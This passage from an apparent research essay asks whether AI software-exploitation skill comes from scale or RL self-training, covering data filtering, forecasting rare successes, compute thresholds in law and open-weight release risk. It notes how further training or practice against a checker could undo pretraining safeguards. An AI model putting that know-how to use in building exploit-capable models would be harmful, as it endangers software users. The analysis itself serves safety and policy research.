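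*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing relevant text before pretraining brought a model close to chance on some questions about biological threats, with little effect on its general knowledge. Those questions tested knowledge, but exploiting software also requires long work with a running program, so the same kind of filtering might have less effect on that ability. Removing all the relevant text is also hard. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents also discards good data. If a model trained on imperfectly filtered text can still write exploits, it may have learned from what the filter missed.

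To measure what a teacher adds, the laboratory could train one copy of the model on the teacher's successes and another on the model's own, using the same number of successes on the same tasks. Both the teacher and the model would need to have solved these tasks, because the teacher's successes would otherwise include harder ones. If the two copies did equally well, the model would not have needed the teacher for those tasks. A third copy could also train on the teacher's solutions to the harder tasks, to show whether the teacher helped mainly by solving what the model could not.

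### Measuring successes that almost never happen

All these comparisons are difficult when most of the models score close to zero. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so 3,000 attempts would cost $9 million to $15 million.

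They propose making the test easier by a known amount. In one version, the model sees the beginning of a worked solution; in another, it sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model influences each word it writes. If $s$ is the share of problems solved, their formula, apart from adjustments for the lowest and highest scores a model can get, amounts to

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = k_0 + k_1 C + k_2 H,$$

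where $C$ is the logarithm of the model's size or pretraining compute, $H$ is the amount of help, and $k_0$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants fitted to the scores. They fit this to small models at many levels of help, then set $H$ to zero and read off the prediction for a larger model without help.

On a set of school mathematics problems, a forecast from models pretrained with at most $10^{20}$ operations came within 3 percentage points of the 25.9% scored by a model pretrained with $10^{23}$. A standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across three mathematics and general-knowledge tests, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. In the version with a stronger model, using several training runs for most model sizes, instead of only the original run for each, reduced the average error from 10.2 points to 3.3.

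The formula has the same log-odds form as the one for the crossed experiment, so a laboratory could add a term for help and measure all 16 combinations at several levels of help. This would assume that help raises every model's log-odds by the same amount. That assumption failed for some of van Adrichem and colleagues' smaller models, which solved at most 12% of the school problems even when given the entire solution. The method could also misjudge a model's ability to work without hints if self-training taught the model to use hints better.

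Nobody has shown that this method works for exploits. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test agents or dangerous abilities, though they suggest that replaying part of a successful attempt could serve as the hint. The method also needs a worked solution for every problem, and many ExploitGym tasks have no working exploit. A collection of exploits built for this purpose would need careful protection.

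An experimenter can instead measure the probability a model assigns to a correct step, which takes less compute than sampling until the model produces that step. In Yu and colleagues' study, this measure ranked ten very different models well. When van Adrichem and colleagues tried a related measure on models with nearly equal scores, it ranked them only weakly on one test and no better than chance on another. Such measures might reveal a large effect of scale or self-training but probably not a small interaction between them.

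*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a different method, which uses the ten highest success probabilities in a sample of prompts to predict the highest in a much larger set. It might help estimate a model's chance of exploiting the easiest of a million flaws. It would be less useful for estimating the chance on one particular flaw, and the forecast can vary a good deal from sample to sample.

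### Cost, secrecy and danger

The chess experiment needed little compute because the models were small. Running 2,000 steps of RL on a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours on a single modern graphics processor. A model that small has no realistic chance of exploiting a browser. An equivalent experiment on software exploitation needs at least some models large enough to succeed occasionally, and several of them have to be pretrained from scratch.

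Short runs could lower the cost. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that the early part of an RL run predicted how its later gains would level off, and that different RL methods reach different performance ceilings. A poor method would therefore make self-training look weaker than it is. A laboratory could save more by starting from a published family of models, as Tan and colleagues did, but it would have little control over the text and tasks those models had already been trained on.

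Large developers already have much of the necessary material, including checkpoints and records of the compute and tasks used. They have commercial reasons to keep it private, and publishing a detailed account of what makes a model good at exploits would also help anyone who wanted to build such a model.

The experiment is itself dangerous, because its most informative combinations are models trained on purpose to attack software. Someone could steal their parameters or copy the training method. Keeping the models on secure computers and not publishing them would reduce that risk but not remove it. Training a strong new model that can attack software just to settle this question seems hard to justify while safer experiments remain undone.

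### Safer stand-ins

Crash reproduction is one possible stand-in for exploitation, and it suits a large experiment. According to Xiaomi, OSS-Fuzz supplies tens of thousands of manually confirmed cases, more than are available for any other kind of security task. However, models differ far more in how well they exploit flaws than in how well they trigger them, so a result about crashes might not hold for exploits. Crash reproduction also carries risk, since Xiaomi describes it as a foundation for exploit development.

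Toy programs would be safer still, because the skill the models learned would be of little direct use against real software. A laboratory could invent a simple computer with its own instructions and memory rules, write flawed programs for it and train small models from scratch to take control of them. As in the chess study, the laboratory would know everything the models had seen and could test all the combinations. But because the invented computer would be unlike real ones, the experiment couldn't measure the value of reading real code and security advisories, which is most of the argument for scale. A toy program would also lack the size and disorder of a browser, where much of the work is finding out what the program is doing.

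A developer could instead let outside evaluators examine its records and test its saved checkpoints on secure machines. Nobody would have to train a new attacker, and the evidence would concern the models that matter most. But the comparison would be less controlled, because developers change many things between checkpoints. The evaluators would also have to trust that the records were complete. I expect most of the value would come from testing a few checkpoints from before and after RL, with many attempts at each exploit.

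That goes well beyond the usual outside test of a finished model. Before the open-weight model Apertus 1.5 was released, the security firm Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested how useful it was for cyberattacks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model was of limited use and well below other common open-weight models, partly because it could not keep to the output formats that automation requires. Such a test helps developers decide whether to release a model, but it cannot show how the model acquired its skills or how much it would improve with practice.

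### What the law counts and what a release permits

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ and includes the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

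If scale alone produced the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, a legal threshold on training compute would identify risky models fairly well. If self-training matters as much, the threshold can miss risky models even when it counts self-training compute, because reinforcement learning (RL) can change a model greatly with little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A model just below the threshold could receive that much RL and remain below it. By the rough estimate used earlier, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's pretraining took about $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the European threshold, yet its reported ExploitGym score of 17.8% is close to Mythos Preview's in May. The test conditions may have differed, but the result is a good reason not to treat compute below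 the threshold as a sign of safety.

If each route needs the other, a compute threshold could still work if regulators kept adjusting it as training improved. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a new kind of post-training raised performance, newer models would exceed the scores predicted for their compute. They also found a way to estimate the best attainable scores with about a fifth of the usual testing, and regulators could use such estimates to decide when a threshold has become too high. If exploitation depends mainly on general coding skill, rules about security training would miss much of the risk, and testing models directly for exploitation would be more useful than either those rules or a compute threshold.

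Anyone who downloads a model's open weights can train it further, so the risk of releasing them depends partly on what that training can add. If the ability to exploit vulnerabilities comes from scale alone, a careful test before release gives a fair picture of what recipients will get. If it requires both scale and self-training, publishing a large model gives recipients the expensive part, and those with a good checker may be able to do the self-training themselves. If self-training works at any size, small models need the same care, and withholding only the largest would do little. In the last two cases, developers should test a model both as they plan to release it and after further training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

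Removing knowledge during pretraining may increase how much of that further training is needed. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model to predict such text badly. For a model with one billion parameters, undoing both steps took over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing the filter alone. But the study measured how well the model predicted medical text, and its simulated attacker trained the model on more of that text. Someone who wanted exploits could instead let the model practise against a checker, and a defence that slows relearning from text might be much less effective against that.
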